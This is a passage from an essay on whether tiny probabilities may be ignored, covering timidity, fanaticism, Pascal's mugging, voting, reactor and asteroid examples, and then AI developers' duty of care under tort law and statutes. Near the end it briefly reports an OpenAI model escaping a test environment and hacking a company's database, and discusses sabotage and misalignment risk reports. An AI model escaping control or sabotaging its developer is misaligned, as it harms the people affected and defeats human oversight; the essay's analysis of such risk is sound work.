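Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 becomes timid especially abruptly. If she values each additional year equally, she accepts 9,205 exchanges and refuses the next, though it is no worse than the others. By then she has already given up a guaranteed year for a chance of about one in 10,000, so the threshold has not protected her from a reckless gamble.

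Timidity is even stranger when applied to harms, which duties of rescue and care aim to prevent. With the same threshold of one in 10,000, a chance of killing a billion people that is just below the threshold counts for less than a chance of killing one person that is just above it.

The rule also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. Suppose that a distant galaxy has a chance slightly below one in 10,000 of containing a million happy people, and that we can choose between two projects. The first would create a trillion times as many people here, but only if the distant people exist. The second would create just a million, and only if the distant people do not exist and some extremely improbable event happens. This would raise the total chance of a million people existing somewhere to slightly above one in 10,000. The first project offers far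 more people with a far higher probability, but its good outcome falls below the threshold, whereas the second project brings the chance of a million people existing above it. The rule therefore favours the second project, and would not have done so if the distant galaxy had been certain to be empty.

People can be timid without using a threshold if they hold that there is an upper limit to how good things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible for goods such as saving lives. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to the limit. A coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ years on heads and an hour of misery on tails could then be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An upper limit can also make long shots better than safer options. If history has almost certainly been wonderful, the world is almost certainly near the limit already,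 and benefiting everyone alive adds very little. An act that benefits a few people only in the unlikely event that historians have covered up a terrible past could be better, because the benefit would count for more in that case.

### Living without a threshold

Fanaticism also has problems. A fanatic values a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives more than any of its possible results, so however many lives she wins, she would swap them for another go. This conflicts with the natural principle that if one option is better than every possible result of a second, it is better than the second. It also makes her vulnerable to a money pump, which Kosonen takes from Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose the fanatic has a game that always pays one life more than the standard one. She knows that once she sees the result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a standard game, so she pays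 $50 now to prevent the exchange. Since money pumps can be built both against fanatics and against people who ignore small probabilities, they are a weaker argument for either side than they first appear.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops a way to assign different values to different infinite goods, which gives the St Petersburg game a fairly low infinite value. But it notes that on many theories of infinite value, including ones that make such distinctions, a tiny chance of an infinite good still beats every finite good. It also casts doubt on solving the problem by changing how we treat infinity, since much the same trouble arises with very large finite goods.

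The remaining option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do this and discuss it only briefly. Someone who denied transitivity could think that each of the devil's exchanges was an improvement and yet that the last ticket was worse than the first. The devil could then charge her to have the first ticket back and repeat the exchanges.

On balance, fanaticism may be the least bad of the three as an account of which prospects are better. The main evidence against it is that it looks absurd, but as Beckstead and Thomas say, people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. In any real case they would also suspect a trick, as Pascal does. Christian Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully avoid fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles: that preferences are not circular, that one should respect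 a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be made better or worse.

Accepting fanaticism about value does not settle what people owe each other. Beckstead and Thomas do not assume that everyone must always choose the best prospect, and a duty of rescue limits how much a person must sacrifice. How well this limit protects Pascal depends on which of the two formulas for unlikely rescues is right. Suppose that nobody has to give up more than $1 million, even to save the whole world with certainty, and that a mugger's story has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. If Pascal owes the smaller of this limit and the expected value of the lives, at $6 million each, he owes the full $1 million once the mugger claims to hold about 170 trillion people. If Pascal owes only the limit multiplied by the probability, he owes a ten-millionth of a cent, however many people the mugger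 claims to hold.

The second formula protects Pascal's money without a threshold, but it is also timid. If saving a million people is enough to raise the required sacrifice to its limit, he must pay $500,000 for a 50% chance of saving them but only $499,000 for a 49.9% chance of saving a billion. This is less troubling in an account of duty than in an account of value, because he can still believe that saving the billion matters far more.

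## Many small chances and one large outcome

Pascal's mugging is a single encounter, but many small chances come in large numbers. Millions of people vote in the same election, and a nuclear reactor has thousands of parts that might fail on any day. Anyone who wants to ignore small chances in cases like these has to decide what the threshold applies to. This *unit of choice* can be anything from one act to everything a group does together. As Huemer's example of the courts showed, a threshold can allow each act in a series but forbid the series as a whole.

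### A vote and a reactor

In 1979, Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius in one essay, and Allen Buchanan in another, claimed that people who try to do the most good should ignore tiny chances. If so, such people would have no reason to vote or to support a revolution. Derek Parfit replied in *Correspondence* (1981), a two-page letter to a journal, and developed the reply in section 27 of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues there that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when they affect very many people, or when people take them very many times.

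His example of the first kind is an American presidential election in which one candidate, Superior, would be better for the country. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely fought state has about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. There were then about 200 million Americans. If Superior's victory would bring the average American a net benefit of *b*, the expected benefit of one vote for Superior is

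200,000,000 × *b* ÷ 100,000,000 = 2*b*

Voting is therefore worthwhile if *b* is more than half of what it costs to vote. If an hour at the polling station costs the voter $20, Superior's victory only has to be worth more than $10 to the average American, and Parfit thinks one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it is. A selfish voter would reach a different answer, because even if Superior's victory were worth $10,000 to her, her vote would be worth only a hundredth of a cent to her.

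The argument depends heavily on the one-in-100-million estimate, which Parfit admits is difficult to make. In a state that the same party always wins, the chance could easily be one in 10 billion, and then Superior would have to be worth more than $1,000 to the average American. The voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is only 60% confident, and a mistake would do as much harm as a correct choice would do good, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if she were certain. Both points give some people good reason to stay at home because they reduce the expected benefit. A threshold of one in a million would instead excuse every voter in the country, however much depended on the election.

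Parfit's other example is a nuclear engineer. He allows that worrying about a one-in-a-million risk to a single person may be irrational, but most people think an engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million. He then supposes that each of the many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there are many reactors, it won't be long before the risk has run a million times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

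1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A million independent one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe produce one catastrophe on average, but they don't make a catastrophe certain. About 37% of the time there will be none, and sometimes there will be two or more.

Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 such components, and that the failures are independent. The probability that an engineer should compare with her threshold depends on what she counts as one risk:

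| What the engineer considers | Times the risk runs | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One component for a day | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| One component for a year | 365 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| One reactor for a day | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One reactor for a year | 365,000 | About 31% |
| All the reactors for ten days | 1 million | About 63% |

With a threshold of one in 10,000, she may ignore a component if she considers its risk a day at a time, but not if she considers it a year at a time. Expected value doesn't have this problem. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and each life is valued at $6 million, removing the risk from one component is worth $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year. The rate is the same, so a safer component that is worth its price for a day is also worth it for a year.

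A defender of thresholds can deal with repeated risks by assessing them together over a longer period or across a larger system. This doesn't help with a single small chance of a very large harm. If an engineer will only ever run one test, and it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, there are no other tests to include, and she may still ignore the risk under the threshold.

### Five million launches

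Most people who could help prevent a large disaster can truthfully say that their own help is very unlikely to decide whether it happens. Kosonen calls this excuse the No Difference Argument, which holds that one should ignore the possibility of making a difference because its probability is so small. She criticizes its use against trying to prevent human extinction, for instance by funding AI safety, but the argument would apply equally to voters. In Kosonen's cases each act has a small chance of deciding the outcome, whereas in the problem Fanciullo discusses in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, a group causes a bad outcome although no member's act makes any difference.

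In her main example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough are launched, one will probably succeed. Each launch has a small cost. An operator faces three possibilities: the asteroid hits whatever she does, it misses whatever she does, or her launch decides the outcome. If she ignores the last possibility as too improbable, launching has a cost and no benefit. If all the operators reason this way, none of them launches, and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

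Kosonen doesn't give figures, but we can add some. Suppose there are 5 million defences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, and that the asteroid will certainly hit if they all fail. If everyone launches, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 1 − *e*⁻⁵ ≈ 99.3%

The first launch adds one in a million to humanity's chance of survival, but the last adds much less. It matters only if the other 4,999,999 defences have all failed, which has a probability of about 0.7%, so it adds

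0.000001 × *e*⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0000000067

or about 7 in a billion. With 8 billion people on Earth, even this saves about 54 lives on average. If a launch costs $1 million and a life is worth $6 million, launches remain worthwhile until there have been about 10.8 million of them. An operator who compares expected costs and benefits therefore launches, and she doesn't need to think of herself as part of a group. She only needs to estimate what the other operators will do.

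One proposal Kosonen considers is to lower the threshold until the operators no longer fail together, but any fixed threshold above zero fails in some version of the case. A threshold of one in 100 million would work fairly well here. The operators would stop after about 4.6 million launches, when the next launch would reduce the risk by less than the threshold, and the remaining risk would be 1%. But if there were 5 billion defences, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of working, no operator would have to launch under the same threshold.

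Kosonen also describes a version in which many asteroids are approaching, each is very unlikely to hit, and each operator can stop only one. With 5 million asteroids, each with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will hit if nobody acts. An operator who ignores her own asteroid's one-in-a-million chance will do nothing. In this version, an operator's contribution to the chance that no asteroid hits *grows* as others act. The first to stop an asteroid raises that chance by only about 7 in a billion, because another asteroid will probably hit anyway, while the last raises it by one in a million.

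Large numbers help only if the chances are at least partly independent. Suppose that all 5 million defences rely on the same theory of guidance, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, and that any of them will work if the theory is correct. Launching all of them then has the same one-in-a-million chance of success as launching one. Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal's mugging. Even if a vast number of people each face the mugger, paying him remains a bad bet for the group, because he has magical powers either in every case or in none. Someone can therefore judge the asteroid defences as a group without being committed to paying the mugger.

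The same sort of joint failure can occur without a threshold. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) find in *On the desire to make a difference* that when people care about the difference they personally make and are averse to risk, their preferences lead to a strong form of collective defeat. For example, a million donors might each prefer saving one life for certain to an independent one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. If they all choose the certain option, they save a million people, whereas the long shots together would almost certainly have saved about 2 million.

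Kosonen concludes that if someone who accepts a threshold considers only her own choices, she will take part in disasters that everyone acting together could have prevented. If she considers whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference, she avoids this, but she can't excuse herself by pointing out how little she adds.

### Reasons to judge the group

Kosonen mentions several possible justifications for considering the group. One is Parfit's view that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Chappell (2021) illustrates this in *Parfit's Ethics* with two people who shoot someone at the same moment. If either shot alone would have been fatal, neither shooter made the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they killed him. Parfit makes a similar claim about benefits. In one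 of his examples, a thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and someone will then divide the water equally among a thousand thirsty, wounded men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice, but everyone ought to pour because together they greatly relieve the men's thirst.

Under this principle, the asteroid operators should launch, but Parfit doesn't need it for small chances. He uses it mainly for cases where looking at one act at a time misses something, such as the two shooters. When a single act has a small chance of doing a great deal of good, he multiplies the chance by the size of the benefit. It would be odd to hold that a one-in-a-million chance is worth nothing by itself and then use a principle about groups to give it value.

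The group's chance of success can also be a bad guide to what one more person should do. Suppose 30 million operators have already launched. The group is practically certain to succeed, but another launch adds less than one chance in 10¹⁹, worth about half a cent at $6 million a life. Parfit also recognises this danger, and rejects the idea that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. As Chappell explains, that idea could lead someone to join a rescue that would save 100 people without her help, when she could have saved ten others elsewhere.

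Kosonen discusses two other philosophers who base a person's reasons on what a group can do. Alexander Dietz argues that groups have reasons to act, which can give their members reasons to do their part. Julia Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as it is unsettled whether the outcome will occur and whether enough people will contribute. Nefsky's condition seems useful for people who arrive late, because a launch no longer helps once the result is settled. But Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would apply it to the asteroid, since each launch has its own small chance of working whatever the others do, and Nefsky doesn't count such cases as collective harm.

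Another justification is rule-consequentialism, which holds that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Humanity would almost certainly survive if everyone accepted "launch if you can", but not if everyone accepted "ignore one-in-a-million chances". A sensible rule would also need a stopping point, ideally where the burden of another launch would outweigh its expected benefit. The rule would therefore probably be much the same as the expected-value calculation, perhaps simplified for operators who can't count the other launches.

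A commenter on an online *Summary* of Kosonen's argument asks why a person should care what would happen if everyone followed her rule, since she can't choose what everyone else does. The commenter also objects, more generally, that the group's probability of success isn't part of any option open to her. She can launch or not launch, and working out what the whole group could achieve means considering options she doesn't have. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go should therefore compare the likely results of her own two options.

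This objection seems right, but it weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for launching. Her own launch adds a small chance of saving everyone, and if she gives that chance its ordinary weight, she has a strong reason to launch. Appealing to the group was supposed to avoid a threshold's bad results, and without that appeal those results remain. The commenter doesn't deny this, and allows that ignoring small differences could still be wrong for some other reason.

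Evidential decision theory offers a way to bring in other people without claiming to control them. It recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the best expected results on the assumption that one performs it. If the operators all think alike, one operator's decision to launch is evidence that the others will launch too. Suppose she would otherwise expect nobody else to act, but that her own launch makes it one percentage point more likely that all the others will do the same. Assuming that she launches then raises the probability of survival by about

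0.01 × 0.993 ≈ 1%

which is nearly 10,000 times what her own launch could cause. This may put it above her threshold. Causal decision theory counts only what her act brings about, so it leaves her with the original one in a million.

How well this works depends on how similar people are. If the operators come from different countries and reason in different ways, one of them may learn almost nothing about the others' choices from her own. The commenter doubts that the correlations between people's choices on Earth are strong enough to matter much, though they might be if there were a vast number of similar people across the universe. It would also be strange if a person's duty to help stop an asteroid lapsed because she was unlike other people.

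### Which acts belong together

Considering a person's own acts together is easier to defend. Bradley Monton, who defends thresholds in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and Nicholas Smith would both evaluate relevantly similar choices by the same person together. As Kosonen reports their view, the person shouldn't ignore a small chance if the total probability across those choices is above the threshold. This handles the case of Parfit's engineer, because she faces the same decision about each component and each day and can settle all of them by adopting a policy.

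Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, makes a similar suggestion for a rule that limits how much extreme outcomes can count. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the rule sets a ceiling at an outcome so good that the chance of anything better is at most one in 2,000, and any better outcome counts as only that good. A one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize counts for nothing by itself. But a policy of taking 10,000 independent chances like it has about a 1% chance of winning at least once, so under the policy the prize does count.

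The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses driving as an example. It starts from an estimate that a 500-mile car journey carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, or about 2 in a billion per mile. A driver who ignores risks below one in 10 million and decides at the start of every mile whether to wear a seatbelt will never wear one. Over 500,000 miles, her risk of death would be about one in 1,000. The essay recommends making one decision for all the miles.

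A commenter offers a different explanation. If the driver decides against wearing a seatbelt today for reasons that apply equally well tomorrow, she'll probably make the same decision tomorrow. She can therefore count the effect of today's decision on her future ones, and this effect may be above her threshold even if today's risk isn't. The essay's author replies that the problem doesn't depend on this effect, because a driver who decided afresh every mile, with no decision influencing another, would still never wear a seatbelt.

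Evaluating a person's choices together also has odd results. The essay's author accepts that someone who would only ever drive one mile might reasonably skip the seatbelt, while someone driving the same mile as part of a lifetime of driving should wear one. That may be tolerable when a driver risks only her own life, but it is much worse for a duty of care. A careless driver who will never drive again endangers a pedestrian just as much as an equally careless one who drives every day, and it would be strange if the first owed the pedestrian less care.

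It is also hard to say which choices are similar. Another commenter asks about someone whose lifetime risks from driving and from cycling are each below her threshold, but whose total risk is above it. If she considers them separately, she needs neither a seatbelt nor a helmet. But then she could also divide the driving into main roads and side roads. The essay's author suggests grouping all the decisions that might kill her. People make so many of these decisions that the threshold would then exclude few risks.

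The commenter then imagines 8 billion people who can each accept a trivial inconvenience to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of some terrible pain. If they all separately decide to ignore the chance, about 8,000 of them will suffer the pain. Everyone agrees that this is worse than 8 billion trivial inconveniences, yet nobody can criticise anyone else's decision without criticising her own. The essay's author is willing to say that they all chose rationally and that the 8,000 were unlucky. But if each person's inconvenience would protect *someone else*, the author is much more inclined to consider all the choices together.

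That distinction matters for duties of rescue and care, which concern risks to other people. A person may be free to gamble with her own comfort, and if she loses she has only herself to blame. That doesn't excuse her when a stranger suffers because she wouldn't put up with a trivial inconvenience. However, this reason to take the stranger's one-in-a-million risk seriously applies even when nobody else faces a similar choice, and it is little stronger when many people do.

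Groups of different people are even harder to define. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, AI systems or intelligent aliens would count as members. One might include only people engaged in a common project, but they could then fail jointly with everyone outside it. In her example, each of many planets faces an asteroid and has one defence that is very unlikely to work. If there are 5 million planets and each defence has a one-in-a-million chance, there is a 99.3% chance of saving at least one planet if they all try. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only themselves and ignore chances that small, no planet will be saved.

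Including the other planets solves this, but it makes the duty of an operator on Earth depend on events in distant galaxies. Her launch has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the Earth however many other planets there are. On this approach, she should launch if there are millions of other planets in the same position but need not if there are none. She would also have to guess how many there are, because she cannot know. By contrast, the expected value of her launch is 8,000 lives in either case.

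A rule that requires less sacrifice when the chance of helping is small can create the same problem as a threshold. Suppose again that nobody has to give up more than $1 million, even to save the world with certainty. If a person owes only this limit multiplied by the amount by which she raises the chance of success, the first asteroid operator owes at most $1 and the last less than a cent. If a launch costs $2, then under this formula, which allowed Pascal to refuse the mugger, none of the operators has to launch, although for $10 million in total they would almost certainly save everyone. If each instead owes the smaller of $1 million and the expected value of the lives she would save, she has to spend the $2.

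## What reasonable care asks of AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI systems will have created the danger themselves if one of their systems causes a catastrophe, whereas the operators in Kosonen's example did not send the asteroid. These companies therefore owe other people the duty of reasonable care, as the cricket club and the ship's engineer did.

American tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers. He defends negligence as the best basis for their liability, but many other legal scholars want a stricter rule.

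### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, someone who causes a harm must pay for it however careful she was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. The court doesn't have to ask how probable the harm was or what it would have cost to prevent, but a company has to consider both in advance because it will pay for any harm it causes.

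The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants states to apply strict liability to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In July it published a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, destroys $1 billion of property or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies make the relevant decisions privately in their own labs.

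The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed case for strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, that developers impose risks on other people. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". A claimant normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks the claim fails if no precaution would have worked, because courts don't treat the decision to build the model as itself a failure of care.

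Ramakrishnan replies that they can. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and Lord Reid's remark that some cricket grounds should not be used at all. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

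Courts may find a release negligent, but it would be a big step for a jury to decide that a company should never have released a model that millions of people find useful. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims and leave the question to legislators.

He has two main objections to strict liability. The first is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did while receiving only part of the benefit. A model that teaches programming very well will occasionally teach someone who uses the skill to steal. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might make the model much less helpful to everybody else. This objection has less force against the institute's bill, which covers only catastrophes, though Ramakrishnan points out that even dangerous abilities can be widely useful, as when defenders need tools that find security flaws.

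The second objection concerns harms too large for a developer to pay for. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety regimes, and the last two columns below add each regime's cost to the remaining expected losses.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to the developer, if always liable | Total cost to everyone |
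|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability a selfish developer would choose the basic regime. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for an accident if it took reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million instead of $60 million.

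But under the Hand formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive regime, because moving up from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected damage. If courts required this, the selfish developer would go back to the basic regime and accept the risk of losing everything. On these figures, negligence gives better incentives than strict liability only if courts set a standard below the Hand formula's.

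Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something egregious, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, he thinks a jury should be free to infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. This would address much of the institute's complaint about locked labs.

But he does not think any liability rule is enough. The prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their models' dangers and publishing what they find, and society relies heavily on these companies to understand those dangers. A developer already facing ruin may also take wild risks in the hope of recovering. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check on developers before anyone is hurt.

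### The Hand formula for human extinction

Suppose a precaution would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves, on average,

8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,200 lives

At $10 million a life, a round figure above the $6 million used so far, this precaution is worth $82 billion, counting only people alive now. Under the marginal version of the Hand formula, a developer that could take the precaution for less would be negligent not to.

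Much smaller reductions would also be worth paying for. Since the total loss from extinction is $82 quadrillion, the extra $150 million for the comprehensive safety regime would be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about one in 550 million. An afternoon of an engineer's time, at $500, would be justified by a reduction of about one in 160 trillion. But nobody could tell whether a particular afternoon's work had lowered the probability by that much, or even whether it had raised it.

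The burden of a precaution includes what the public loses as well as the developer's own expenses. If six more months of testing deprived the public of $20 billion in benefits, including medical ones, the testing would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than about one in 4 million to be justified. Such losses are a serious consideration for someone who thinks AI will do a great deal of good, but very costly precautions against quite small risks can still be justified.

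A developer's duty of care is a duty not to harm people, so it arguably depends on what the developer's own model might do, even if a less careful rival would release a similar model anyway. Holding back would then remove the chance that the developer's own model kills everyone, while hardly changing the chance that *some* model does. These two probabilities can differ, as they do for the medicine that kills one patient in 10,000 and saves another. A developer might argue that the rival's release excuses its own, but a factory owner could hardly excuse poisoning a river by saying that the factory next door was about to do it. If every developer used this excuse, they could all release dangerous models together, much as Kosonen's operators all fail to launch.

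### Nobody left to sue

A court would find this calculation very hard to use. Negligence law compensates people after an injury, and as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), risky conduct alone does not give anyone a claim. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be an injury but no claimant or judge. The amount a developer can expect to pay therefore rises with the size of the disaster until the company has lost everything, and falls to zero if nobody survives.

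Even when people survive, they may receive little compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what it could pay. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" amounts seem unfair.

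Weil has proposed collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages if the developer had also risked a catastrophe that could not be compensated, but only to the extent that the best precautions against the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. He also suggests that legislatures require developers to carry insurance, so that a company could not train or release a dangerous model until an insurer agreed to cover it.

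This might work for disasters that a company could almost afford. For extinction the sums are too large. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an ordinary accident and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. To charge the developer for the second risk, worth $82 billion, through the first, a court would have to award

$82 billion ÷ 0.001 = $82 trillion

for a single accident, which is more than half of what the world produces in a year. Weil also accepts that his scheme would do little about dangers that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first.

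Courts would also have to decide whose probabilities to use. One expert might testify that a safety test would have lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, while another puts the figure at one in a trillion. The test is worth $8.2 trillion on the first estimate and $82,000 on the second. If a jury gave the first expert a 10% chance of being right and weighted the two estimates accordingly, it would value the test at about $820 billion. But a civil claimant has to prove her claim on the balance of probabilities, so the jury may well ask which expert is more likely to be right, and then use $82,000. That would ignore a 10% chance that the test was worth trillions, and 10% is far higher than any threshold proposed for de minimis risks.

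Courts can avoid some of this difficulty when a precaution also protects against smaller disasters. If a $50 million test halves a one-in-500 chance of a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage, it prevents $100 million of expected damage. Reasonable care then requires the test whatever the chance of extinction, just as the ship's engineer had to stop the oil spill whether or not he thought of fire. But this doesn't help with precautions that protect only against the worst outcomes.

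### The San Francisco lawsuit

Plaintiffs can also avoid these problems by asking a judge to act before the harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

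Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. They are not suing for negligence. The law allows judges to order a company to stop such practices, though private claimants generally must show they have lost money or property. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

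The companies' warnings are good evidence that a catastrophe is foreseeable, but much weaker evidence of how much a freeze on five American companies would reduce the risk, which is the quantity used in the marginal Hand formula. The lawsuit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about incentives, because the nonprofits would have had less to quote if the companies had said less about the dangers.

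### What the statutes require

California nearly wrote the duty of care into an AI statute in 2024. The bill, which Choi quotes, referred to the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed the following year, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and deals mainly with transparency. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

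SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as evading the developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

The word "catastrophic" therefore sets a minimum for the harm but not for its probability. "Foreseeable" excludes very little here because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues observe, warnings from AI experts and companies tend to make misuse foreseeable. There is also a precedent, since an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database in July 2026.

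The word "material" could set a minimum probability. Lord Reid used it for the risks that the cricket club had to take seriously, meaning those likely enough to matter. But in a 1988 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If California's courts took that approach, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could easily be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not.

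Either way, the legal effect of a risk falling below the floor is fairly modest under SB 53. The developer need not cover that risk in its framework. The statute doesn't forbid a company to release a model, however high the risk, and it doesn't replace the ordinary law of negligence. Its findings, as Ramakrishnan notes, refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a standard with no minimum probability.

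The version of New York's RAISE Act that the State Senate passed in 2025 went further, forbidding large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Whether a risk is unreasonable normally depends on how burdensome it would be to avoid, so this wording calls for weighing the risk against that burden and sets no minimum probability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's transparency rules, and it takes effect in January 2027.

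Other legislators have borrowed California's wording. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly uses "foreseeable and material risk", and a federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses "material risk". A different Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. American law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a *substantial* risk, so under this bill such a developer could ignore a small risk of an enormous disaster without being liable, even if it could have removed the risk cheaply.

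The main rule in the institute's model bill doesn't mention probability. It makes a developer liable for any catastrophe its own model causes, however improbable it seemed. But a developer that lets other people download its model is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes from their use of it, so a court would have to consider probability in those cases.

### Limits in numbers

Some researchers would prefer a number to these adjectives. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discussed the idea in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI. A *risk threshold* limits how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* limits what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological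 weapon.

They thought risk thresholds were better in principle but too difficult to measure. They therefore advised companies to choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold then works like one of Adler's screens, because the company uses it to decide when to investigate further or add protections.

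Later proposals have not produced an agreed number. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining their own risk tiers and explaining which they consider acceptable. The same year, the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced system would escape human control, as physicists had calculated the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

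Regulators would find it hard to borrow a limit on extinction risk from older safety rules, because two possible limits differ by a factor of roughly a billion. Britain treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual. Regulators who applied that limit to extinction would accept 8,200 expected deaths a year. Under the limit that Kent derived from the rules for nuclear waste, they would accept a yearly chance of extinction of about one in 10¹⁵.

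### Showing that a risk is negligible

To rely on any of these limits, a developer would have to show that its risk fell below it. Anthropic has published the most detailed attempts to assess the risk from a company's own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that the company's models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.) In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

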